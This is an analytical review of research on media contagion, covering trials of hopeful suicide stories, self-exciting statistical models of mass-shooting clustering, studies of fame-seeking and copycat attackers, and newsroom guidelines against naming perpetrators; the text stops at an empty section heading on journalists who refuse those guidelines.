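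The team tested 45 features of the articles one at a time. Chance alone would make about two appear significant, and 11 did, so the results are unlikely to be pure noise. But articles printed in the same newspaper on the same day were paired with the same change in suicides, so the study had far fewer independent observations than articles.

Some of the Austrian study's results also ran against the guidelines. Suicides rose after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for support services. The team suggested that newspapers often surrounded expert comment with alarming claims. Editors may also be more likely to call an expert and print a helpline number when suicide is already in the news. Neither association was significant after adjustment for other features, and neither is a good reason to leave out a helpline number.

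Randomised trials give a better test of whether hopeful stories help. For *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues obtained individual data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. The materials ranged from a 30-second video to a three-hour documentary, and several were newspaper articles of about two pages. Comparison groups saw something similar in form but unrelated to suicide, such as a website about the Boy Scouts.

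| Who and what the analysis covered | Trials | People with follow-up data | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation, vulnerable people, personal stories | 6 | 569 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| Suicidal ideation, everyone, personal stories | 6 | 1,138 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Suicidal ideation, vulnerable people, including stories told by peers or professionals | 8 | 876 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |
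| Willingness to seek help, vulnerable people, personal stories | 4 | 362 | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43) |

A negative figure in the first three rows means less suicidal ideation. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.22 means that the average vulnerable person who saw a hopeful story scored lower than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The second row suggests that people with little vulnerability benefited little or not at all.

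Who tells the story also seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. In *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention*, Till, Tran and Niederkrotenthaler tested interviews with prevention experts that contained no personal story of recovery. In the pooled data, vulnerable people who read them scored no better than those who read about preventing influenza.

The main result needs several qualifications. The team had registered a plan to compare more and less vulnerable people, but later made the vulnerable group its main analysis. That was sensible, since prevention is meant to reach these people, but the only clearly positive result in the table depends on that choice. "Vulnerable" also often meant only that a person scored in the upper half of an ordinary sample. *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, the trial aimed at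 people at higher risk, contributed only 21 people with an attempt in the past year to the main analysis.

Four of the six trials in that analysis measured ideation through people's reasons for living, so the "fall in ideation" partly reflects stronger reasons for living. Members of the reviewing team ran all eight trials, six in Austria and two in Australia. Half measured the outcome immediately after the story, and none followed people for more than four weeks. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they had outside researchers grade the trials for bias.

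Newer work tests the idea in other media and countries. Arendt (2025), in *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect*, tested posts about hope and recovery, and MedUni Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported a protective effect on Instagram and similar platforms. That result is also Austrian, so it does little to show whether the effect holds elsewhere. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, participants in an experiment found coping stories hopeful and unlike anything they had seen in their newspapers. Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, filmed American survivors of suicidal crises telling their stories. Their pilot tested whether young people found the films acceptable, and it had no comparison group.

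### Logic's song and the helpline

The trials do not show whether a hopeful story can change behaviour outside a study. Something close to an accidental test came in April 2017, when the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", named after the number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988. In the song a caller tells the Lifeline that he does not want to live, and in the video the call is the turning point in a young man's recovery.

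Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline calls and suicides*, used daily records from 2010 onwards to forecast calls and suicides. They compared the forecasts with the actual numbers around three events: the song's release and Logic's performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammys. They used the number of Twitter posts about the song to measure how long public attention lasted after each event, for a total of 34 days across the three.

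Over those days the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9% (4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (36 to 453), a fall of 5.5%. Helpline calls also tend to jump after celebrity suicides, so an increase in calls can be a sign of distress, but here deaths appeared to fall.

The evidence that calls rose is solid, but the evidence that suicides fell is fragile. Suicides were below the forecast after each of the three events, though none of these falls was significant by itself. Suicides were slightly above the forecast during two smaller bursts of attention, when the video came out and when the news reported the rise in calls, and the overall fall was no longer significant when the team included those days. However, the team had planned the three-event analysis in advance and adjusted for several celebrity suicides and for *13 Reasons Why*, released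 four weeks before the song. No one knows whether the people who called, or the people who might otherwise have died, had heard the song.

### Comparing harm and protection

The Toronto study of print reports, *Is the narrative the message*, is the most direct comparison of the two effects. Suicides declined over time after reports with a protective narrative, increased after those with a harmful one, and did not change substantially after those with neither. The study was not an experiment, but its results agree with the Austrian ones, and both suggest that the effect of a report depends on its content. A newspaper that never mentioned suicide would avoid the harmful stories but also lose the protective ones. For this reason, guidelines discourage sensational detail and also encourage stories of coping, as *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti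 Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes. Anyone adapting them to another subject would have to work out what a report should include as well as what it should omit, and find separate evidence for each.

The evidence of harm is stronger on the most important outcome, because the population studies count deaths. However, those studies lack random assignment, and the experiments on articles do not support their findings. The protective evidence comes from randomized trials, but it shows only a small, short-lived change in questionnaire answers among some readers. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found only four published studies of how suicides changed after stories about suicidal thoughts. Three suggested a decrease and one found no association. Coping stories may well save some lives, but nobody has shown this convincingly. The trials found no sign that such stories harm vulnerable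 people, so printing one carries little risk even if it has no benefit.

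## Statistical models of whether mass shootings trigger more shootings

The monthly comparisons common in suicide research work poorly for mass killings because these killings are too infrequent. From 2006 to 2013, the United States had 232 incidents in which someone killed at least four people, or about one every 12.5 days. Comparing the month before an attack with the month after would usually mean comparing two or three incidents with two or three others. Researchers therefore study the spacing of the dates to see whether attacks cluster more than they would by chance.

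Mass shootings would often occur close together by chance alone. In January 2023, two gunmen attacked people in California two days apart. The Trace (2023), an American news site that covers gun violence, reported no clear evidence that the first attack inspired the second. If mass killings occurred at random at the 2006–2013 rate, about one in seven gaps between them would be two days or shorter, so a few pairs this close together are not evidence of contagion.

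### How a self-exciting model works

Seismologists use self-exciting models to describe aftershocks. Each earthquake raises the chance of another, and the extra risk fades with time. Applied to attacks, the model splits the daily rate into a background rate, which would exist without any contagion, and a temporary addition from each past attack:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of attacks per day at time t, and μ is the background rate. The sum Σ runs over every earlier attack, and tᵢ is the date of each one. The term e^(−β(t − tᵢ)) equals 1 just after an attack and then shrinks towards 0. The average delay between an attack and the ones it triggers is 1/β days. The extra risk from one attack, added up over all later days, is α, the average number of further attacks it directly triggers.

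Suppose the background rate is 0.057 attacks a day, α is 0.28 and the average delay is 13.3 days. On a day with no recent attack, the expected number of attacks is 0.057. Just after an attack, it rises by 0.28 ÷ 13.3 = 0.021, to 0.078. Thirteen days later, about 0.008 of that increase remains. If a second attack happens on day 10, it adds another 0.021 to the 0.010 left from the first, and the rate reaches 0.088. Researchers fit the model by finding the background rate, α and average delay that make the actual dates most probable, then check whether the fit is much better than with α set to zero.

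### The 2015 estimate

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues were the first to fit such a model to these attacks, in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). They replaced the constant background rate with a running average of the data, so that a slow rise over the years would not look like contagion. They also accounted for weekends, when mass killings were more common, and for the school year.

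| Incidents in the United States | Number | New incidents triggered by each (95% interval) | Average delay in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with guns, 2006–2013 | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) |
| Mass killings by other means, 2006–2013 | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) |
| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) |
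| Shootings with three or more people shot and at most three killed, 2005–2013 | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

An estimate of 0.30 means that 100 attacks that would have happened without contagion trigger 30 more, those 30 trigger 9, those 9 trigger about 3, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 143 attacks, of which 43 (30%) are triggered. For school shootings, the same calculation gives 128 attacks, of which 22% are triggered. At the ends of the interval for mass killings with guns, the same 100 attacks would lead to a total of 114 or 227.

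The central estimate is 0.30 new incidents per mass killing, with an interval that begins at 0.12, although the abstract gives the result as "at least" 0.30. The 13 days are an average, and in this model more than a third of the triggered attacks come later than that, but the figure is often misread as a maximum. The Trace, for example, describes the effect as lasting up to 13 days.

The estimate in the last row of the table is nearly identical to the one in the first, but its interval reaches zero. Towers and colleagues therefore did not find significant contagion in the less deadly shootings, but this does not show that those shootings are less contagious than mass killings. The estimates do not support their suggestion that shootings with fewer deaths spread less because they are so frequent that they cause less of a sensation.

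The team tested for contagion "by whatever means" and did not measure publicity. Attacks close together in time were no closer together geographically than other attacks. This fits a national influence such as television news, but also other national influences. The team warned that flaws in the data, which private organisations had compiled, could have produced the pattern.

### The argument over the same data

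Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, reanalysed the 232 killings. They generated 500 random sets of 232 dates and compared their clusters with the real ones. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, but did not rule out copying over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018) that the result came from sorting the gaps between killings into only two bins, up to 14 days and longer. Such sorting can hide differences in timing. Suppose one town has gaps between house fires of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 26 days, and another has gaps of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 30 and 48 days. In both towns the average gap is 11 days and six of the eight gaps are under 14 days, so a test that uses only those two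 facts would treat the towns as identical. A test that uses the exact number of days would detect that the second town has six gaps of three days or less, while the first has one.

Similarly, if the killings occurred purely by chance, 69% of them should fall within 14 days of the previous one. The contagion model predicts 71%, because the extra killings in the first few days are nearly offset by a shortage after about a week. The actual figure was 71%, but with only 232 killings, chance can shift it by several points either way, so this test could not have distinguished the two models. When Towers and colleagues compared the models day by day, the contagion model fitted significantly better, because there were more killings in the first few days than chance predicted. It also fitted better for 102 newer killings, from 2014 to October 2017, which the team had not used to estimate either model.

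This reply is convincing that the test was too weak, because a method that would miss contagion of the expected size provides little evidence against contagion when it finds none. The reply is less convincing as proof of contagion. The contagion model in this comparison had a background rate that could drift over time, while the rival model had a constant one, so some of its advantage may come from the drift. (The 2015 paper's comparison did not have this mismatch.) The extra killings in the first few days could also come from how the data were collected. The list of killings came partly from media reports, and if reporters look harder for similar cases after a prominent one, the list will show a cluster.

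Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson's *Random Acts of Violence?* tested whether mass killings are "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last one gives no information about when the next will come. In the University of Illinois' *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*, King contrasts this with waiting for a bus, where every minute of waiting brings the bus closer. The study's result was mixed, but it often appears alongside Lankford and Tomek's as a second failed replication. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, describe it as a failed replication on the same data, though it used a longer list of 323 mass killings, up to October 2016.

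Each type of killing, such as family killings or public killings, passed the test when analysed separately. All the killings together failed it, a result that fits contagion. Perhaps killings of one type trigger killings of another, but it is hard to see why a public attack would prompt a family murder and not another public attack. More likely, the separate groups were too small for the test to detect anything, or the pooled result reflects something other than contagion. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) re-examined the question with another method. Diouane and Silver summarise the outcome as no prominent contagion among public mass killings, with some evidence of a subtle effect.

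### How the definition changes the answer

Most of the incidents in these lists get little publicity, although the word "contagion" suggests otherwise. *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America*, a 2021 report to the US Justice Department by the criminologist James Alan Fox, breaks down a later version of the list that Towers used. In nearly half of the shootings with four or more deaths, a gunman killed members of his own family. Nearly a fifth were committed for profit, such as the murder of witnesses to a robbery. Only 23% were the public attacks that dominate national news.

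The Gun Violence Archive uses a still broader definition, counting any incident with four or more people shot. It recorded 2,957 incidents from 2013 to 2020. Nearly half had no deaths, and only 7% had four or more. The magazine *Mother Jones* counts only indiscriminate public attacks, mostly with at least four deaths, and recorded 119 from 1982 to 2020.

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, ran one self-exciting model (also called a Hawkes process) on four such lists. Their method estimates, for every pair of shootings, the probability that the earlier one triggered the later one. It works out the shape of the effect from those probabilities instead of assuming that the extra risk fades in a smooth curve.

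| List | Shootings | Further shootings triggered by each | Share of those that came within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| *Mother Jones*, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

Most of these figures are better explained by changes in the background rate of shootings than by contagion, although Boyd and Molyneux take them as a sign that earlier work had underestimated contagion. Their model assumes a constant background rate, so it can only explain a busy period as shootings triggering other shootings. *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) reports more than one shooting a day in the Gun Violence Archive in June, July and August, and fewer than one every two days in January. A model with a constant background rate will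 attribute the summer increase to contagion. The *Mother Jones* list is small, and 40% of its shootings fall in its last five years. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a background rate that changes over time might fit better.

The *Mother Jones* result is still informative about short-term contagion. If news coverage spreads violence within days, the effect should be largest for the attacks on that list, which received the most national publicity. By the model's estimate, each of them led to only about 0.01 further attacks in the next two weeks.

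### Measuring the news coverage

Fox argues that earlier studies went wrong by not measuring media attention, since attacks can cluster for other reasons, such as economic conditions. He also gives the example of school shootings, which happen only in term time, although Towers and colleagues had adjusted for that.

In 2021 Fox and four co-authors published a study of public mass shootings since 2000 that included news coverage. The Trace reports that they counted stories in more than a dozen major newspapers, on several television news programmes and on the Associated Press wire. Their self-exciting model treats shootings and news stories as two series of events. It estimates how much each shooting and each news story raises the rate of later shootings and later news stories.

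Media coverage rose sharply after public mass shootings, especially in the first three days, but not after other kinds of mass shooting. The extra coverage had little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term. The researchers also found no sign that shootings strongly triggered one another, through coverage or otherwise.

This study fits the question best of the timing studies, because it covers the attacks that people worry about and measures media coverage, the suspected cause. Its weakness is its small sample. Fox's database holds 165 public mass shootings from 1976 to 2020, and the study used only those since 2000. A sample this small can rule out a strong effect but not a weak one. Nearly every attack of this type also gets heavy coverage at once, so there are hardly any attacks without it to compare with the rest.

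### Disasters that push shootings off the news

The economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker looked for days when the news carried less about shootings for unrelated reasons, such as a large disaster abroad taking up time on the evening news. Suppose that shootings usually fill 4% of the programme and the following week has 5.3 shootings, but when a distant heatwave leads the news, shootings fill 3% and the following week has 4.5. The heatwave should not affect an American who is planning an attack in any other way, so the reduced coverage is the likely reason for the 0.8 fewer shootings. Economists call the disaster an instrumental variable.

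Jetter and Walker (2018) applied this to 1,205 editions of *ABC World News Tonight* from January 2013 to June 2016. They measured the share of each programme that went to items with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline, which averaged 3.7%. Their instrument was deaths worldwide from extreme temperatures and wildfires, and their data on mass shootings came from the Gun Violence Archive. In an ordinary regression, they found no relationship between coverage and later shootings once they controlled for the season, the weekday and recent shootings. With the instrument, they estimated that each extra percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more shootings in the next seven days. They calculated that average coverage caused about three shootings a week, or 55% of the total.

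Several checks support the design. Disaster-driven changes in coverage did not predict shootings in the week before, though they might have if something else were driving both. Shootings were no less common on days with many disaster deaths, so attackers did not seem to be avoiding crowded news days. The result held when Jetter and Walker left out American disasters, added other search terms or used a different list of shootings.

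The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. Shootings filled 96% of the programme on the day with the most coverage, in December 2015. Taken literally, the estimate implies about 79 extra shootings in the following week, but the sample averaged little more than five a week and never had more than six in a day. The effect may level off when coverage is already heavy, in which case the estimate applies only to small changes in coverage. But another version of the analysis attributes 96% of all deaths in mass shootings to average news coverage, which leaves almost none for other causes to explain.

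For the ordinary regression to miss an effect this large, some hidden factor must raise coverage while lowering shootings, or the reverse. Jetter and Walker suggest that a crime wave or political unrest might reduce coverage of shootings while causing more of them. That may happen, but it would have to cancel the effect almost exactly.

Another concern is that a few extreme days contribute much of the instrument's power. Dropping the 1% of days with the most disaster deaths hardly changed the estimate, but it weakened the link between disasters and coverage below the strength that economists usually require. Most shootings in the Gun Violence Archive also never reach the national news, so the theory must be that coverage of a few famous attacks prompts many ordinary ones.

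The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), deals with some of these problems. An economist's 2022 blog post with the same title describes the new design. The study covers 2006 to 2017 and counts only shootings with four or more victims in the USA Today list. Jetter and Walker removed irrelevant news items by hand, such as reports on the shooting of a film. The instrument is now 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic events in countries where at least 50,000 American emigrants live.

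Coverage again predicted more shootings, and the effect faded after three to four weeks, compared with about 12 days in the earlier version. The estimated effect is still very large, with a typical rise in coverage (one standard deviation) increasing shootings by 73% of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, that would at least double the average number of shootings, whether counted by day or by week.

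Jetter and Walker also test why coverage might matter. Murders overall did not rise with coverage, so the news did not seem to make people more violent in general. Mass shootings were no rarer during the Super Bowl or the Olympics, when an attacker could expect less attention, and they read this as evidence against fame as a motive. That inference is weak, because someone who wants lasting notoriety may not care whether other events draw attention that day. Mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest earlier attacks. This fits imitation but not a short burst of contagion from recent news, since an anniversary comes at least a year after the attack.

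### Attackers who died and attackers who survived

In a January 2026 paper, Diouane and Silver examined whether an attack's influence on later shootings depends on how it ends. They used 200 public mass shootings from August 1966 to September 2024, each with at least four people killed. The attacker died at the scene in 128 of them and survived, at least for a time, in the other 72. Earlier research had found that attacks that end in an arrest get more and longer coverage, so attackers who survive might have more influence.

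Their model has a separate α for each pairing of outcomes. The largest, 0.34 (interval 0.09 to 0.81), was for the effect of attacks whose perpetrator survived on attacks whose perpetrator died. The paper sometimes describes this as the share of "die at the scene" attacks that an earlier attack triggered, but it defines α as the number of new attacks per earlier attack. Since 72 attackers survived, the estimate implies that about 25 of the 128 attacks in which the attacker died, or 19%, were triggered. The interval runs from about 7 attacks in six decades, which would be a minor effect, to 58, nearly half of all such attacks.

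The other three estimates were 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02. The intervals for timing are even wider. The paper gives an average delay of 20 days for the strongest path, but the interval for its decay rate corresponds to delays of 9 days to nearly five months. For attacks in which the perpetrator died, the paper reports a delay of about 20 hours before another of the same type, with an interval of 8 hours to 500 days.

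Even these intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Diouane and Silver used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of values that the researchers consider possible before they look at the data. They allowed only values of α between 0 and 1, so the estimate would have been positive even if the dates showed no contagion. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of an effect in this model.

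The main estimate, for attacks in which the perpetrator died, also comes from a model that did not fit the full period from 1966 to 2024, because the rate had changed over the decades. When Diouane and Silver split the data at 2000, the fit was acceptable. The strongest path was then 0.10 (0.003 to 0.35) before 2000 and 0.25 (0.04 to 0.55) afterwards, and the delays shrank to between two and five days. The full-period model's 20-day delay is longer than the delay in either half, which suggests that some of the contagion it estimated was a slow change in the background rate.

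It is also unclear whether the model suits their question. They write that, because attacks take long planning, they are studying whether one attacker's fate influences the next attacker's, not whether one attack leads to another. If news of an arrest only changed how someone already planning an attack meant it to end, the total number of attacks would stay the same and more of them would end in the attacker's death. A self-exciting model cannot represent this, because in it one attack can influence later ones only by adding to their number.

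### What a few hundred attacks can show

Some kinds of American mass killing seem to cluster in time slightly more than chance predicts. Towers and colleagues found this, and King and Jacobson's pooled result is consistent with it. But the clustering is clearest in broad datasets that include many family killings and robberies, and faint or absent in the public attacks that get the most coverage. If news reports were responsible, we would expect the reverse. Only Jetter and Walker's design isolates the effect of coverage, and their estimates are too large to accept at face value.

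The small number of attacks limits what any method can detect. Diouane and Silver's data include 123 public mass shootings from 2000 to September 2024, about one every 73 days. If they came at random, about 21 of the gaps between them would be shorter than two weeks, though chance could easily produce anywhere from 13 to 29. If each attack triggered 0.30 others after an average of 13 days, there would be about 34 short gaps, and researchers would probably notice. If each triggered 0.10, there would be about 26, well within that range. Yet contagion at that rate would have caused about 12 attacks in 25 years.

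Strong short-term contagion among public mass shootings is therefore unlikely, while weak contagion is quite possible and would be very hard to detect.

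## Case studies of fame-seeking attackers and the rule against naming them

Timing models use only the dates of attacks, so they cannot show whether one attacker had studied another. Criminologists look for evidence of this in what attackers wrote, posted online or told friends and police. This material can identify a copycat attack directly, but it is much less useful for estimating how many attacks would have happened anyway, because someone who already intends to kill may pick a famous predecessor to imitate.

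### Attackers who said they wanted fame

For *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, Lankford (2016) searched notes, videos, government reports, news coverage and earlier research for attackers who had openly expressed a wish for fame. He found 24, who attacked between 1966 and 2015. Leaving a note, staging the crime dramatically or claiming a political cause was not enough to qualify. He then compared the 18 Americans among them with 201 other American attackers on a list compiled by the New York City Police Department.

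| Average per attacker | Said they wanted fame (18) | Others (201) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20.4 | 34.5 |
| People killed | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| People wounded | 8.0 | 3.9 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the 18 attackers killed 130 people, and two attacks, at Virginia Tech in 2007 and Sandy Hook in 2012, account for nearly 60 of those deaths. The other 16 attackers killed an average of about 4.5 people each.

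Lankford's search may also have exaggerated the gap. Police and journalists look harder for a motive when more people have died, so they are more likely to discover a wish for fame after a deadlier attack. But some of the 201 probably wanted fame and never said so, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Lankford took every case he could find instead of a random sample, so nobody can say which error is larger.

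Lankford suggests that attackers who want fame have a reason to kill more people, since deadlier attacks get more coverage. Dolan (2023), in *Fame-seeking mass shooters diversify their attacks to gain attention, study suggests*, describes later research that complicates this, in which Maurizio Porfiri's team at New York University examined 189 mass shootings from 1966 to 2021. According to Eurasia Review, the team found that fame-seekers planned to attack novel places and victims, and that surprising attacks brought them fame even after controlling for the number of deaths. Porfiri said such attackers were not necessarily trying to kill more people.

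### Copying that takes years

PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters* describes the largest study of attackers and their role models, which Lankford and Jason Silva published in November 2024. They collected 205 cases from 1966 to 2022 in which clear evidence, such as the attacker's own writings, linked the attacker to an earlier one. Nearly 80% of these attackers struck more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was almost eight years. The true average may be longer, because the data stop in 2022 and some recent attackers will have imitators who have not yet acted.

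Lankford and Silva ran 2,000 simulations that paired the copycats with random attackers from a list of 857, to see how alike two attackers would be by chance. The real pairs were more alike in age, sex and race than the random pairs, and nearly three times as likely to share the same type of location. The 98% match in sex means little by itself, since about 95% of attackers are male. Copycats killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. Lankford and Silva suggest this may be "generation loss", in which a copy is weaker than the original. Selection could also explain it, because attackers tend to become role models when their attacks are unusually deadly, so most later attacks will be less deadly.

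These findings are compatible with weak short-term contagion, because models of short-term contagion can hardly detect slow copying. If triggered attacks come 13 days later on average, the chance that one comes more than a year later is below one in a billion, so the model will count an attack eight years after its inspiration as part of the background rate. The running average that Towers and colleagues used as their background rate would also hide slow copying.

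The 1999 attack on Columbine High School in Colorado is the clearest example of an attack that inspired copycats. Lankford and Madfis's *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* cites a count of 21 copycat attacks and 53 thwarted plots in the United States over 15 years. Twenty-one attacks is a lot of harm from one example, but the chance of one in any given fortnight was roughly 1 in 19, far too small a change for a model to detect. Self-exciting models also usually assume that every attack is equally likely to trigger others, while copycats mostly imitate a few notorious ones.

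The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research body in New York State, found that attackers whose planning it could trace spent an average of about 10 months planning, though some attacked the same day they began. Diouane and Silver note that long planning periods may make attacks less susceptible to short-term contagion.

Role-model studies cannot show how many attacks the role models caused, because they begin with people who attacked and look back for an influence. They do not count the many others who have read obsessively about Columbine and never hurt anyone. An obsession with an earlier attacker might cause violence, or it might be an early sign of an intention that was already there. Even in the second case it would be a useful warning, and Lankford advises families to treat it as one.

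### The proposal to withhold names and faces

In 2017, Lankford and Eric Madfis proposed that news organisations stop publishing attackers' names and photographs, including those of past attackers, but report everything else in as much detail as they like. They allow an exception while police are searching for an escaped suspect. Editors could also publish a photograph or video with real news value if they blurred the attacker's face.

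Lankford and Madfis argue mainly that some would-be attackers would lose interest if they could not become known for their attacks, just as many artists and inventors would if nobody could ever learn who had done the work. By Lankford's 2016 figures, even a rule that deterred every declared fame-seeker would have prevented only 18 of 219 American attacks, or 8%. But those attacks accounted for about 18% of the deaths, and the real share of fame-seekers is probably higher, since many attackers leave no record of their motives. The rule might also reduce copying by people who do not want fame themselves but admire someone who has it.

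Two older campaigns make similar demands. Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after their son died in the 2012 attack on a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, No Notoriety asks journalists to use an attacker's name no more than once in an article and never in a headline, and not to publish the attacker's statements or videos. Don't Name Them, based at Texas State University, asks journalists to focus on victims and the people who stop attacks instead of suspects. Lankford and Madfis think these campaigns go too far, because researchers and families need details of attackers' lives to recognise warning signs. In an interview with Journalist's Resource, Lankford said 149 experts had signed a letter supporting the narrower proposal.

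Lankford and Madfis point out that the media already withhold some information. American television does not show spectators who run onto the field during a game, and newspapers rarely name victims of sexual assault. Canadian reporters covered a 2016 school shooting in La Loche, Saskatchewan, in detail without identifying the 17-year-old suspect, who could not be named because of his age. These examples are good evidence that newsrooms could follow the rule, but they do not show that following it would prevent attacks.

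Lankford and Madfis's instruction to report everything else would allow any amount of detail about how an attack was carried out. That is hard to reconcile with the suicide research, where the strongest evidence that a particular detail matters concerns the method. The 2024 study also found that copycats tend to choose similar places and meet similar ends, so they may copy the act as well as the person.

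### Adapting the suicide guidelines

In January 2017 the American charity SAVE (Suicide Awareness Voices of Education) announced a rival set of rules, which it called the first recommendations for reporting on mass shootings (*First-Ever Recommendations For Reporting On Mass Shootings And Blogging On Suicide*, 2017). Its partners included the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, and suicide experts from several countries. The suggestions "in many ways parallel" the advice on suicide, according to HuffPost's *The Media's Role in Preventing Mass Shootings*.

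The table compares common advice on suicide, mostly from the World Health Organization, with the text of SAVE's *Recommendations for Reporting on Mass Shootings*.

| Advice on reporting suicide | SAVE's advice on reporting mass shootings |
|---|---|
| Avoid sensational language | Do not sensationalise, for example by ranking an attack as the deadliest since an earlier one |
| Leave out pictures of the scene | Avoid graphic pictures of the scene |
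| Withhold notes and messages the person left | Quote the attacker's writings only if they add important information |
| Do not state or describe the method | No direct equivalent, but crop weapons and uniforms out of photographs of the attacker |
| Keep the story out of prominent positions | No equivalent |
| Tell readers where to find help | Give a helpline and describe warning signs |

SAVE also added advice with no close counterpart in the suicide rules, which deal with a person who has harmed nobody else. It asks reporters to minimise coverage of the attacker, use the attacker's photograph sparingly and never place it beside a victim's. It suggests that they present facts about the attacker and describe the behaviour as illegal and harmful, instead of using the attacker's name often. Its advice on names is milder than the Lankford and Madfis rule, but its advice on tone and on attackers'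 writings is stricter. *A Call to the Media to Change Reporting Practices* (Schildkraut, 2019) later applied the World Health Organization's rules to mass shootings more literally, including the one against prominent placement.

The reporting rules were carried over from suicide to mass shootings without the same kind of evidence. The four works SAVE lists in support examine whether violence spreads, not whether the recommended reporting reduces it. Its claim that responsible reporting "can reduce risk" was therefore an inference from suicide. In Poynter's short version of the advice, McBride (2017) wrote more cautiously that experts were still trying to determine how coverage contributes to contagion.

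The advice on warning signs is easier to justify because its value does not depend on contagion. The Rockefeller Institute found that 85.7% of attackers had told others of violent thoughts or intentions beforehand, mostly in person. Reporting what friends and relatives noticed could help others recognise a threat.

### What newsrooms changed

Early coverage concentrated on attackers. Pacific Standard's *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence?* cites an analysis of *New York Times* coverage of 91 shootings from 2000 to 2012, which found far more articles about the killers than about their victims. It also cites a study of 4,934 newspaper photographs published after three attacks, which found that papers pictured individual attackers 16 times as often as individual victims. A per-person ratio will be high whenever one attacker has many victims, and the study's totals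 are less lopsided. The Trace (2018) reports that 26.8% of the photographs after the Virginia Tech attack showed the attacker and 20.5% focused on the victims, while only 2.2% showed the attacker after Sandy Hook.

Thomas Hrach of the University of Memphis counted how often news articles named attackers in the week after mass shootings from 1999 to 2021. In *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings* (2022), he reports that deadlier attacks led to more naming throughout the period, but that after adjusting for the number of deaths, naming declined from 2012. He had not yet published the full analysis at that point. The decline began five years before SAVE's recommendations, so they cannot have started it. Victims' families in Aurora had asked officials not to name the attacker, and many police forces have since stopped saying attackers' names aloud at press conferences.

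The change was uneven. Local newspapers named the attacker in a larger share of their articles after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, than after Columbine, and more often in headlines and opening paragraphs. Savillo, of the progressive watchdog Media Matters, counted how often cable news named the attackers in the three days or so after each of two attacks in 2022. *Cable news repeatedly aired names of Buffalo and Uvalde mass shooters* reports totals of 108 mentions on Fox News, 47 on CNN and 24 on MSNBC. Without a similar count from earlier years, these figures cannot show whether cable news had changed.

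Kelly McBride, an ethicist at Poynter, describes how many editors came to accept limits on naming attackers. In Poynter (2019), she recalls that she and other journalists criticised anchors who refused to say attackers' names, because a near-total ban could block reporting on who had missed the warnings. They found SAVE's advice easier to accept. After an attack in Virginia Beach in 2019, she writes, most newspapers and television stations used the name only where necessary, usually about a third of the way into the story. McBride credits convincing evidence for the change, but the evidence on contagion was disputed. The request to editors had also become more moderate, which may have mattered at least as much.

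After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern told parliament that she would never speak his name, The Independent reports. Some of the country's major media organisations then promised to limit coverage of statements at his trial that championed white supremacist or terrorist ideology, as far as open justice allowed. Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am* calls this the most prominent endorsement yet of "strategic silence". The attacker pleaded guilty in 2020, so there was no trial to fully test the promise.

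### Why some journalists refuse

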